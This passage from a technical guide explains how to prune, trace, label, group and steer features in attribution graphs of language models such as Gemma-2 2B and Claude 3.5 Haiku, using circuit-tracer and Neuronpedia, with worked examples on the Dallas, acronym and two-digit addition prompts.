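
Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers the completeness score by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Below the default, removing each node loses a noticeable part of the explanation. Raising the threshold above 0.9 mostly adds nodes that contribute very little.

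Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their default is arbitrary. They picked it by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph readable. Across their test prompts, they could generally cut the number of nodes tenfold with a 20% drop in the completeness score.

The table covers one short prompt, and the same threshold can leave a graph of very different size in another setup. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* pruned graphs of Gemma-2 2B at 0.7 and had about 585 features left, over twenty times as many as in the acronym graph at the same threshold. The two cases differ in prompts, model and transcoders, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them. The same study had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get between 40 and 80 features.

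The study tested a threshold of 0.4 on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, where the model has to find a state or country before it can name the capital. For 99 of them, the pruned graph still contained a feature for the intermediate place. This is encouraging for confirming a known mechanism, but it is weaker support for exploring an unknown one, because the researchers already knew which feature to look for.

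#### How far the circuit depends on the setting

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures how much the pruned graph changes with the researcher's choice of thresholds. Parekh computed each graph once, for short factual prompts on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then pruned it at several pairs of thresholds and counted how often each edge survived.

One comparison used three pairs of node and edge thresholds: 0.6 and 0.95 (the tightest), 0.8 and 0.98 (the defaults), and 0.9 and 0.99 (the loosest). Each graph contains the next smaller one, so the edges that survived at all three settings are those of the tightest graph. That graph has 625 edges, or 2.5% of all those that appeared at any setting. Another 73% appeared only at the loosest. These figures imply about 25,000 edges at the loosest setting and under 7,000 at the defaults.

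Parekh therefore also used nine pairs of thresholds that produced different kinds of circuits, such as few nodes with many edges or many nodes with few edges. On average, two of these circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges. Parekh deliberately chose pairs that were far apart, so ordinary users' circuits would differ less. Still, two careful researchers can publish visibly different circuits from the same graph.

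His remedy is to keep only the edges that survive at every setting. This consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that appeared at any setting. On Gemma-2 2B it held about 81% of the total absolute edge weight, a measure that favors a few strong edges. To test the circuit causally, he copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer into the model's run on the original prompt. This moved the output toward the other answer 57% as far as copying every node that appeared at any setting. Copying an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

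That test covered only 20 prompts, and oddly, nodes matched to the consensus nodes by influence did worse than random ones. The number of settings an edge survived was only weakly related to its measured effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29. On 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the best single setting for that prompt beat the consensus, though a researcher can't know in advance which setting that is. The stable edges are a sensible place to start reading, but surviving every setting doesn't prove that an edge matters.

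### Why cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths

The type of transcoder strongly affects how many nodes a threshold leaves, because it changes path length. Ameisen and colleagues measure path length with the same matrix $A$, by finding how much of the tokens' influence arrives within one step, two steps and so on. In the small example, 0.325 of E's influence takes two steps and 0.54 takes three, and the average is 2.6 steps.

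On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones, with 10 million features in each set. This is partly because models have to amplify information repeatedly to keep it available. In many language models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and each layer rescales them before reading them, so information that stays the same size shrinks relative to everything added later. Each amplification adds a node to a per-layer graph, which is why that graph has a chain of Copenhagen features, whereas one cross-layer node can represent the whole series.

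Longer paths make pruning harder. Total influence equals the average path length, so a per-layer graph has more influence spread over more nodes, and the software has to keep more of them to reach 80% of the total. Long chains also break easily. If pruning removes one link, a researcher tracing backward from the output has to stop there, even though the rest of the chain is still on screen. Longer paths probably explain part of the gap between the 27-node acronym graph and the 585 features on Gemma-2 2B, since the Gemma study used per-layer transcoders.

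A researcher using per-layer transcoders should therefore expect to need a lower node threshold for a graph of the same size, and should check any chain that ends abruptly at a higher threshold. If cross-layer transcoders are available, as they are for Gemma-2 2B, switching to them may help more than changing the threshold, though the shorter graph can hide real steps.

### Long prompts, node caps and computing cost

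Pruning thresholds control what is shown from a graph that already exists, but on long prompts the problem is building the graph. The software finds the edges into each node by running one backward pass, which starts at the node and works back through the model to everything that fed it. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, and so to the length of the prompt.

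Memory use grows faster than prompt length. At a hundred active features per token, a 200-token prompt has 20,000 features, and a full table of the edges between them takes about 1.6 GB at four bytes per entry. A 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 features and would need 40 GB.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by computing only the important part of the graph, a procedure they call adaptive attribution:

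1. Start at the output nodes and compute their incoming edges.
2. Estimate the influence of every feature found so far. Features whose own inputs are still unknown count as errors.
3. Take the most influential of these features and compute their incoming edges.
4. Repeat until the number of explored nodes reaches a set limit.

By default, circuit-tracer limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes. The library handles backward passes in batches of 256, so a graph of that size takes about 30 batches. At a hundred features per token, a prompt reaches the limit at about 75 tokens. In longer prompts, the graph omits some features, and changing the pruning threshold cannot restore them. Users can raise the limit with the `--max_feature_nodes` option if the GPU has enough memory.

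*DifFRACT* uses a similar expansion for an image-generation model, then adds its own step, which merges the separate nodes for a feature that is active at many positions in the image. Merging cut a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000 before any pruning. The merged node records where the feature was active, and the total of the edge weights doesn't change. However, an edge of +2 at one position and −2 at another would cancel out and vanish. Merging would lose more for text, where it usually matters which word a feature responded to.

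A capped graph may cover only a small part of the model's activity when the input includes an image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traced Gemma 3 4B, which turns each picture into 256 tokens. Each of the 34 layers had its own transcoder, which kept up to 48 features active at each position. One picture can produce about 418,000 active features, and the study's cap of 7,500 covers less than 2% of them. The method relies on those being the influential ones. The adaptive procedure is designed to select these, but it can only estimate each feature's influence.

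One graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes to generate on an H100. Going by the overhead Parekh reports, a graph for a short text prompt on a small model would take a little over three seconds. After pruning at the default thresholds, the image graphs usually had fewer than 2,000 features.

Collecting the examples that show what each feature responds to takes far longer. For one graph with about 1,000 features, it took 20 hours on the same type of GPU. The team collected examples only for features that survived pruning, because doing it for every feature would have taken even longer. With public transcoders for text models, someone has usually collected the examples already, so raising the threshold only takes more of the reader's time. Researchers who have to generate their own examples should settle the threshold first.

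In Parekh's test, pruning a graph at several settings and comparing the results added only 0.19 seconds to the computation. This is fast enough to try several thresholds for every graph that leads to a claim.

### Choosing a threshold

The defaults of 0.8 and 0.98 are a reasonable starting point, mainly because other people's graphs use them. Before changing them, the researcher should check the graph's overall scores. If these are low before pruning, error nodes account for much of the computation, and raising the threshold mostly adds more error nodes.

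The right threshold also depends on the purpose. To get an overview of an unfamiliar prompt, it makes sense to lower the node threshold until the graph has few enough nodes to go through, even if this means 0.4 on a per-layer graph. To make a claim about a particular path, researchers should raise the threshold again, to 0.9 or 0.95, around the nodes on that path. To find out which features don't contribute, they should work from the raw graph, since a node's absence from a pruned graph shows only that its influence was small.

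F3 in the small example suggests a test for a missing input. If a feature is active but its visible incoming edges add up to a negative number, or to much less than its activation, pruning has hidden an important input. A circuit-tracer user can run this check in Python on the saved raw graph by listing a node's strongest inputs before and after pruning. The check is most useful for the few nodes the explanation depends on, because it would flag small gaps at almost every other node.

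A researcher comparing two prompts can prune both graphs with the same thresholds or to the same number of nodes. Equal thresholds keep the same share of influence but can leave 50 nodes in one graph and 500 in the other. Graphs with equal node counts are easier to read side by side, but pruning then removes more of the explanation of the larger computation. Equal thresholds are the better choice for most comparisons, with node counts and completeness scores reported alongside to show how unequal the graphs are.

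### Reporting it

A reader who wants to reproduce a published circuit needs more than the picture. The essential details are:

- the model, the transcoder set and the version of the tool
- the node threshold and the edge threshold
- the cap on feature nodes, and whether the prompt reached it
- which output tokens the graph explains, and their probabilities
- the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning
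- the completeness and replacement scores before and after pruning

The list should include the output tokens because the ranking depends on them. By default, circuit-tracer weights up to ten candidate tokens by probability. If a researcher instead traces back from a single token, or from the difference between two, a feature's influence can change enough to move it across the threshold.

To show how the main finding depends on the threshold, a researcher could also prune the same graph at node thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and report which steps of the proposed mechanism appear in all three. A step that appears only at 0.9 may still be real, as F1 was, but readers should know that it depends on the threshold and needs support from an experiment on the model.

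## Following a path and labelling its features

After pruning, a researcher still has to find the chains of nodes that lead from the prompt to the output and work out what each node represents. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* notes that human tracers often search backward from the output. This makes sense because every remaining node influences the output.

### The main graph view

The main pane shows the prompt's tokens along the bottom from left to right, the model's layers running upward, and the candidate outputs at the top, above the last token. Each node is in the column of the token where it is active and the row of its layer.

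Hanna and colleagues published a Gemma-2 2B graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its node 20_15589_9 represents feature 15589 in layer 20 at position 9, the token "Dallas". The feature is also active on the next token, "is", so it has another node one column to the right.

On this chart, edges run upward and either stay in one column or go to the right. An edge from the "Dallas" column to the "is" column shows that attention moved information between those tokens. An edge within a column usually means that a later layer read something an earlier layer wrote at the same token.

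When the researcher clicks a node, the viewer highlights only the edges that touch it. In a graph of 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, the average node touches less than 1% of the edges. A side pane lists the node's strongest inputs and outputs with their weights, so the researcher can read only the top few.

Edge weights can be positive or negative, and the sign can change the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The name leads to basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Someone who looked only at the size of the edges would conclude that the basketball features support both answers.

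A feature that affects the output only through other features does not appear in the output's list of direct inputs, so the researcher finds it by clicking on the features in between.

Holding Ctrl or Cmd while clicking a node pins it to the subgraph view. The Dallas graph has 26 pinned nodes, made up of the output "Austin", three prompt tokens and 22 features. The link to the graph also records the pruning threshold, which Hanna and colleagues set to 0.6 for this view.

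Anthropic's researchers use a fuller version of the interface, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a grid of panels that users can rearrange to show dozens or thousands of features. They removed some of its analysis tools from the public version and consider that version most useful for inspecting graphs that already have labels.

### Tracing "DAG" back to the prompt

The main worked example in the same paper is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate Caps Lock token, so the output node is the single token "dag", and the graph traces back from that token alone.

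A researcher starts by clicking the output node. Its inputs include the "say DAG" features in the last column. The researcher pins these and clicks one to see its inputs, which promote parts of the acronym. In the labels, an underscore stands for any single letter, so "say DA_" means a feature that promotes tokens starting with "DA". The "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features are all in layer 13 or later, so they appear near the top of the chart.

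Below them, the inputs come from other columns. The "say _A" feature takes its input from features active on the word "Analytics", three columns or more to the left. Attention carried information about the word to the last position, where the "say _A" feature amplified it. The researcher has now reached the prompt, and the same procedure for the other letters gives three main paths:

| Word | Path from the word to the output |
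|---|---|
| Digital | "Digital" → "say D_" → "say DAG" → DAG |
| Analytics | "Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → DAG |
| Group | "Group" → "say G" → "say DAG" → DAG |

The table simplifies the graph. For example, "Digital" also contributes to "say DA_". Each group of features in the table also has a direct edge to the output that bypasses all other features, so attention alone carries part of the effect. Researchers who stop after finding one convincing chain miss such shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, where "Dallas" contributes to the output "Austin" both through "Texas" features and directly.

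The three paths supply the letters, but the model also has to recognize that it should write an acronym and that the prompt already contains its first letter. The output's list of inputs includes features for both. One group is active inside acronyms, and another is active on an N at the start of an acronym.

In the graph, the remaining word, "National", has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

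A researcher could test a similar idea on Qwen3-1.7B using Neuronpedia's graphs with attention units. For each attention unit, Neuronpedia lists the single features behind its attention and the strongest pairs of features, with one feature at the position the unit attends from and one at the position it attends to. On a comparable acronym prompt, the researcher could check whether features for the first word appear in either list.

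### How to label a feature

The feature dashboard, which opens when the researcher selects a feature, holds the evidence for names such as "say _A".

Most of the dashboard is short texts in which the feature was active, with each token highlighted by how strongly the feature activated on it. Anthropic took these texts from public collections of documents and chat conversations. To choose examples, the software runs the model on a large dataset, records every activation of the feature, sorts the activations into ranges from weak to strong, and shows a random sample from each range. According to Hanna and colleagues, the strongest examples are usually the most informative.

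The weaker examples are also worth checking, because a feature often activates weakly on several unrelated things. If a feature is only weakly active on the prompt, the top examples on its dashboard may not show what it is doing there. Researchers should therefore compare its activation on the prompt with the range on the dashboard before they label it from the top examples.

The dashboard's list of promoted and suppressed tokens reflects only the feature's direct connection to the output, so it is more informative for features in late layers.

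**Input features** are common in early layers and respond to a particular token or a group of closely related ones. Researchers label them by looking at the highlighted tokens. For the three features active on "Digital" in the acronym graph, "digital" is a good enough label, but it omits differences between them that could matter on another prompt.

**Output features** are common in late layers, and researchers label them by the tokens they promote. The highlighted words in their activating texts may have nothing in common, but the words right after them often do, so it helps to read one token past each highlight.

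Even a clear "say X" label can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specific features. A "say during" label therefore correctly describes what a feature promotes, but it doesn't mean that the feature is active whenever the model outputs "during".

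Labels that describe spelling have a similar problem. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model really combines several rough rules or whether the transcoder split one rule into pieces. Labelling all of these features "rhymes with bent" hides that uncertainty.

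Middle-layer features are more abstract, and labelling them requires looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighboring nodes together. Researchers at Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found a feature that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones. A label for this feature needs to include both when it is active ("years ending near 11") and what it does ("say a larger number").

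The same study found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. Someone who expected every feature to help with the task might have given this one a label about later years.

Labelling a feature from its neighboring nodes can make the reasoning circular. If researchers call a feature "Texas" because it lies between "Dallas" and "say Austin", they can't then use the label as evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. It is safer to write a first label from the dashboard alone, then look at the neighbors and note any change they lead to in the label.

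A researcher can give most nodes rough labels during a first pass, keep tracing, and spend the time saved on the few features that the final explanation depends on. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels for middle-layer features revealed significant structure in their graphs.

### Automatic labels

A language model writes Neuronpedia's feature labels from each feature's dashboard data, and the label appears when the user hovers over a node. Neuronpedia's older method, based on 2023 work by OpenAI researchers, relied mainly on the tokens where the feature was most active. It often failed on output features, whose activating tokens can be unrelated.

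Lin introduced a replacement, np_max-act-logits, in June 2025. It gives the labelling model three kinds of evidence: the texts where the feature is most active, the tokens immediately after the strongest activations, and the output tokens the feature promotes most. If the tokens after the activations share a pattern, the model writes a label that starts with "say". The instructions also ask for short answers and give examples of padding to avoid, and a final step cleans up the text. Short labels matter in a graph because there is little space to display them.

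Three features from late layers of Gemma-2 2B show the difference:

| Feature | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, number 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
| Layer 20, number 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| Layer 21, number 11060 | A 23-word description, partly inaccurate | "sounds" |

The "say 8" label came from the list of following tokens, all of which were "8". The promoted tokens were unrelated to the number, so a method that added only those would still have failed. The older method missed the pattern even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, as the labeller. It didn't list the following tokens separately, and a better model would not have fixed that.

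The method's developer chose these examples and gave no score on a random sample of features. Lin expected the new method to do worse on subtle patterns across longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens without their full context, but he had not yet found an example of this. Neuronpedia ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the per-layer Gemma-2 2B transcoders, so the labels for earlier layers lack these improvements unless someone has since replaced them.

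The short label "cities" also loses information, since it could equally describe a feature that responds to "Dallas". The method derived the label from the tokens the feature promotes, so "say a city" would be more exact. In the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues manually placed what appears to be the same feature in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city", which makes it clear that the features help to produce the answer.

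Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable, though they don't report a measurement of the difference. One likely reason is that people see the prompt and the surrounding features, while an automatic method usually labels each feature once, from its dashboard, for use in every graph. The comparison dates from early 2025, and the language models that write labels have improved a great deal since then.

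For a single graph, the practical solution is to use automatic labels to decide where to look, then check the labels that matter. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an interface that makes checking easy by showing the automatic explanation with the feature's top tokens and example texts.

### A labelling mistake in two-digit addition

People also make mistakes when they label features from activating texts. Ameisen and colleagues describe several in their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, as in "calc: 36+59=". They thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5, because of what followed it in its activating texts. But the feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Such a sum always ends in 5, so all of these texts fit both labels.

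They found the error by running the model on the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and recording the feature's activation on the "=" token. They plotted these 10,000 values as a square, called an operand plot, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier used such plots for neurons. The plot describes the feature completely on two-digit addition because it covers every possible input.

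The shape of the plot separates labels that look identical in a list of examples. If each feature matched its label exactly, the plots would look like this:

| Label | Active when | Shape of the operand plot | Pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "_6 + _9" | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A grid of separate points | 200 |
| "sum = _5" | The sum ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten apart | 1,000 |
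| "sum = _95" | The sum ends in 95 | One long diagonal line and a very short one in the corner | 100 |

The first two features are both active on 36 + 59, but only the second is active on 32 + 53, whose sum also ends in 5. The wrong label would therefore have predicted activity on 800 pairs where the first feature is inactive.

The mistake also changes the explanation of how the model adds. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs, so if it takes input only from the two numbers, its pre-activation has the form

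$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ that of the second, and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

Suppose the feature detected sums of 5 and was active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left would exceed the activation threshold, so at least one term on the right would too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5.

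No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step from the two numbers. The model needs intermediate features such as "_6 + _9", which work like entries in an addition table. If a feature labelled "sum" has only single-number features as inputs, the label must be wrong, so researchers can catch this error without a plot.

The model's weights also support the corrected label. Ameisen and colleagues examined the feature-to-feature connections that are the same for every prompt and found that features promoting numbers that end in 5 take input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others like them. They published an interactive page for exploring such connections among 2,931 addition features of the 18-layer model.

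Other errors were harder to see. They had trouble distinguishing features that respond to rough magnitudes at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the example texts.

Most subjects have no equivalent of the operand plot, because nobody can list all the possible inputs, such as every request a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse for these subjects, citing dozens of slightly different refusal features. Researchers can still use the method on a small scale by writing inputs for which two candidate labels predict different results.

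A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes a method for interpreting the features in a whole graph. It generates short prompts that isolate individual concepts, uses Neuronpedia to measure how strongly each feature responds to them, and classifies the features by their pattern of responses. If only one label is in doubt, a person can test it by hand in a few minutes. To check the label "Digital" in the acronym graph, for example, they could try the word in lower case, in another language, and in a sentence about fingers.

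### Signs of a wrong path

A path can look convincing and still be wrong or incomplete. A common sign is an active feature with no visible link back to the prompt. The acronym graph, for example, has six "say D_" features but only one "say _A" feature, so pruning that one node would cut the main path from "Analytics". Because "Analytics" would still have a direct edge to the output, a researcher could easily conclude that the model treats the second letter differently from the first. Before accepting that, they should regenerate the graph files with a higher node threshold and look for the missing link.

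An unbroken chain can also be too simple if it comes from cross-layer transcoders. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this. Researchers claiming that one step leads directly to another should check both kinds of graph where both exist.

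Another warning sign is a feature whose input comes mostly from error nodes, where the path ends. The strongest readable input may supply only a small part of the total, so before following it the researcher should work out what share of the absolute input the readable nodes provide. If the share is small, the researcher should label that step "unknown". Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are so common that they block the important circuits altogether.

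The hardest labelling mistake to notice is a label that fits the prompt but not the activating texts, because the researcher has the prompt in mind. For example, a researcher may label a feature "digital" because it is active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, even if most of its examples are about electronics. One remedy is to ask a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt to label the feature from its dashboard. If the two labels differ, the feature may respond to something broader, or to several unrelated things.

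A mismatch doesn't always rule a feature out. Ameisen and colleagues kept the "Michael Jordan" feature that responds more strongly to "synergy", because part of what it responds to was relevant to the prompt. But its label should also mention "synergy", since that might be why the feature is active on a different prompt.

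## Grouping features and testing the groups

By the end of a tracing session, the subgraph view usually holds a few dozen pinned nodes, many of which play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues treat such features as partial contributors to one component of the mechanism and merge them into supernodes, which produces a diagram of about ten boxes. The researcher can then change the features in any box in the running model and see whether the rest of the diagram responds as expected.

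### Which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues group features that share whatever matters for the claim they are making. They use three kinds of similarity:

- **Similar contexts.** The features are active on the same kind of text, like the three "digital" features in the acronym graph.
- **Similar outputs.** The features promote the same tokens, like the six "say D_" features.
- **Similar edges.** The features take input from the same nodes or feed the same later nodes.

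They also generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Otherwise, the group is hard to test. *ADAG* (2026), the paper on Transluce's library, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. If one "Dallas" feature raises "Austin" and another lowers it, the effects of suppressing both partly cancel out, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the group does nothing.

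It also helps to keep features for a concept apart from features that promote the word for it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives a language model grouping rules that separate "Texas" from "say Texas" and put "suppress Texas" in a third group. The same rule is useful when grouping by hand, because "Texas" and "say Texas" are often different steps on the path.

Even with these criteria, some groups are loose. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. The group is good enough to show that the name leads to basketball, but not how the model recognizes the name, because all the steps of that recognition are in one supernode.

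### Building the diagram

In circuit-tracer's interface, the researcher merges pinned nodes into a supernode by holding G and clicking them, then clicks the text under the supernode to name it. Holding G and clicking the x beside a supernode splits it up. The subgraph view redraws the edges after each change, so trying a different grouping takes seconds.

The Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published shows the result. They sorted 19 of its 22 pinned features into five supernodes:

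| Supernode | Features | Token where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The diagram has 12 boxes instead of 26, counting the output, three prompt tokens and three single features. The "Texas" supernode combines features from six layers between 4 and 20.

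Feature 15589 in layer 20 has two nodes. The node on "Dallas" belongs to the "Texas" supernode, and the node on "is" stands alone. Keeping these nodes separate lets the diagram show information moving from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

### How strong an edge between two groups is

To draw an arrow between two supernodes, the software has to combine all the edges between their members. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average:

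$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $S$ is the source group and $T$ is the target group. $A'_{ts}$ is the signed weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into $t$. The weight $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its group.

Suppose a "Texas" group has two features, S1 and S2, and a "say Austin" group has two, T1 and T2. The numbers are invented.

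| Target | From S1 | From S2 | From other groups | From T1 | Total | $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 | 1.0 |
| T2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The "Texas" group supplies 3/4 of T1's input and 1/4 of T2's. T2 counts half as much as T1, because half of its input comes from T1. The edge is therefore

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{1.0 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25}{1.0 + 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

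A plain average would give 0.50. The weighting counts members less when their input comes mostly from other members, since their inputs are little evidence of what drives the group from outside.

A group's members should affect a target in the same direction, because opposite effects cancel in the formula. If the edge from S1 to T1 were −2 instead of +2, the group's share of T1's input would be −0.25 and the formula would give about −0.08. The arrow would almost vanish, although "Texas" features would still account for three quarters of T1's input by absolute size.

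The edge is a share of the target's input, so it does not predict how much the target will change when someone suppresses the source. A group with a thick arrow into a weak target may barely affect the output.

### What the diagram leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues did not score how much of the model's behavior their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but unremarkable features. They suggest that future work could identify unremarkable features in a more principled way by comparing many prompts of the same type and setting aside the features that appear in all of them.

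In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) later scored the hand-made Dallas groups at 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The replacement score means that 70% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes at some point through something outside the groups, so the diagram of these groups is best read as a claim about one route through the model.

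No one has measured whether Anthropic's groups are coherent, either. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to check that the groupings make sense, and they acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information. Two features in one box may play different roles at different depths, and the researchers suspect that this happens with broad labels such as "harmful request".

### Steering a group

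A researcher can test a diagram's predictions in the original model. These predictions, including which groups should stay the same, are best written down before running any experiments. For the Dallas diagram, suppressing "Texas" should weaken "Austin", but the model should still favor naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" group should leave the "Texas" features active but remove the information that the prompt asks for a capital.

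On Neuronpedia, the researcher pins at least one node, clicks "Steer" in the subgraph view, sets a strength for a node or supernode, and reads the model's new answer. Lin demonstrated both Dallas tests on Gemma-2 2B. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Both answers fit the diagram. They are more convincing than a change of answer alone because a damaged model might produce any word, whereas "Albany" is still a state capital.

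The "+ Add Feature" button lets the user add a feature from outside the graph and choose the token position where it acts. Adding a California feature to the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" for the hypothesis but says they do not prove it.

To steer a supernode in circuit-tracer, the researcher lists each member feature with its new value. The library returns the other features' new activations along with the model's output, so the researcher can also check the diagram's predictions for the groups between the supernode and the output.

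Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the state swap on Gemma-2 2B. They made one graph for the Dallas prompt and another for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a "California" group in the second. They multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. On a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

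### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. When researchers change such a feature, adding the change at each of those layers while the model runs can count the effect twice. If a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 computes. Adding the feature's own contribution to layer 3 can then overstate the effect, and the excess can grow over many layers.

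Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers in which to apply the change.
2. Start from the MLP outputs of the normal run and adjust them for the feature's new value at every layer in the range.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these adjusted values.
4. Let the model compute the later layers itself, with the attention patterns fixed at their original values.

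Inside the range, the researcher's change is the only change to the MLP outputs. A feature in layer 3 may respond to a change that runs through layer 5, but its response can't spread normally until after layer 5, because the outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already set. The researcher should therefore look for effects after the range ends.

The choice of end layer can change the result. The "Analytics" features in the acronym graph act mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the range, because the "say" features can't respond to the intervention once the range covers them. A researcher who ended the range at layer 17 might conclude that "Analytics" hardly matters.

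circuit-tracer uses a different method by default. Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so they can react to the change and pass their reactions on. This captures more of the effect, but it repeatedly translates the model's activity into features and back, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because the change is more precise. The library also offers constrained patching, which Hanna and colleagues used for the Dallas swap with a range of layers 16 to 21, and direct-effects patching. Anyone comparing results with Anthropic's papers has to select the constrained method.

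### The test on "36+59="

The addition study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is the most detailed example of testing a diagram by group. The prompt was "calc: 36+59=", and the diagram has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. The last-digit path runs from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" through the "_6 + _9" features to "sum = _5" and then "sum = _95". The other paths combine approximate values, such as "about 30" and "about 59", into the estimate "sum about 92". The model combines this estimate with the last digit to get 95.

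Ameisen and colleagues set each group to the negative of its original activation and recorded the effects on all later groups and on the answer.

| Group suppressed | Groups that weakened | Groups that mostly held |
|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" | "_6 + _9", "sum = _5", "sum = _95" | Rough-size path, including "sum about 92" |
| "about 30" or "about 59" | Rough-size path and the sums that depend on it | Last-digit path |

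This largely matches the diagram. The answers were harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The rough-size path may have still supplied the 9 in the tens place, while the last-digit path, left with only a 9, may have added it to itself to get 18, which ends in 8.

The same explanation predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that such numerology should be taken with "a grain of salt". If the wrong last digit were equally likely to be any of the other nine, at least one of the two predictions would match by chance about 21% of the time, so the 98 is weak support for the doubling explanation.

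Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, which fits the claim that the model computes the size and the last digit separately. The experiment therefore supports the layout of the diagram, but not a rule for what the last-digit path computes when half its input is missing. There may be no sensible rule to find, because a negative activation never occurs in normal use.

Suppressing later groups instead spread the model's answers over a range of numbers, about five wide for "_6 + _9" and wider for "sum = _95". The answers were still roughly the right size, which again fits a diagram with parallel paths.

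### Which results count as evidence

The setup of a steering experiment determines much of its result. If the researcher changes a source feature and keeps the attention patterns fixed, as they were when the graph was built, the target's input must change roughly as the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues describe such effects as nearly forced, and as guaranteed when the range of steered layers ends at the layer where the target reads its input.

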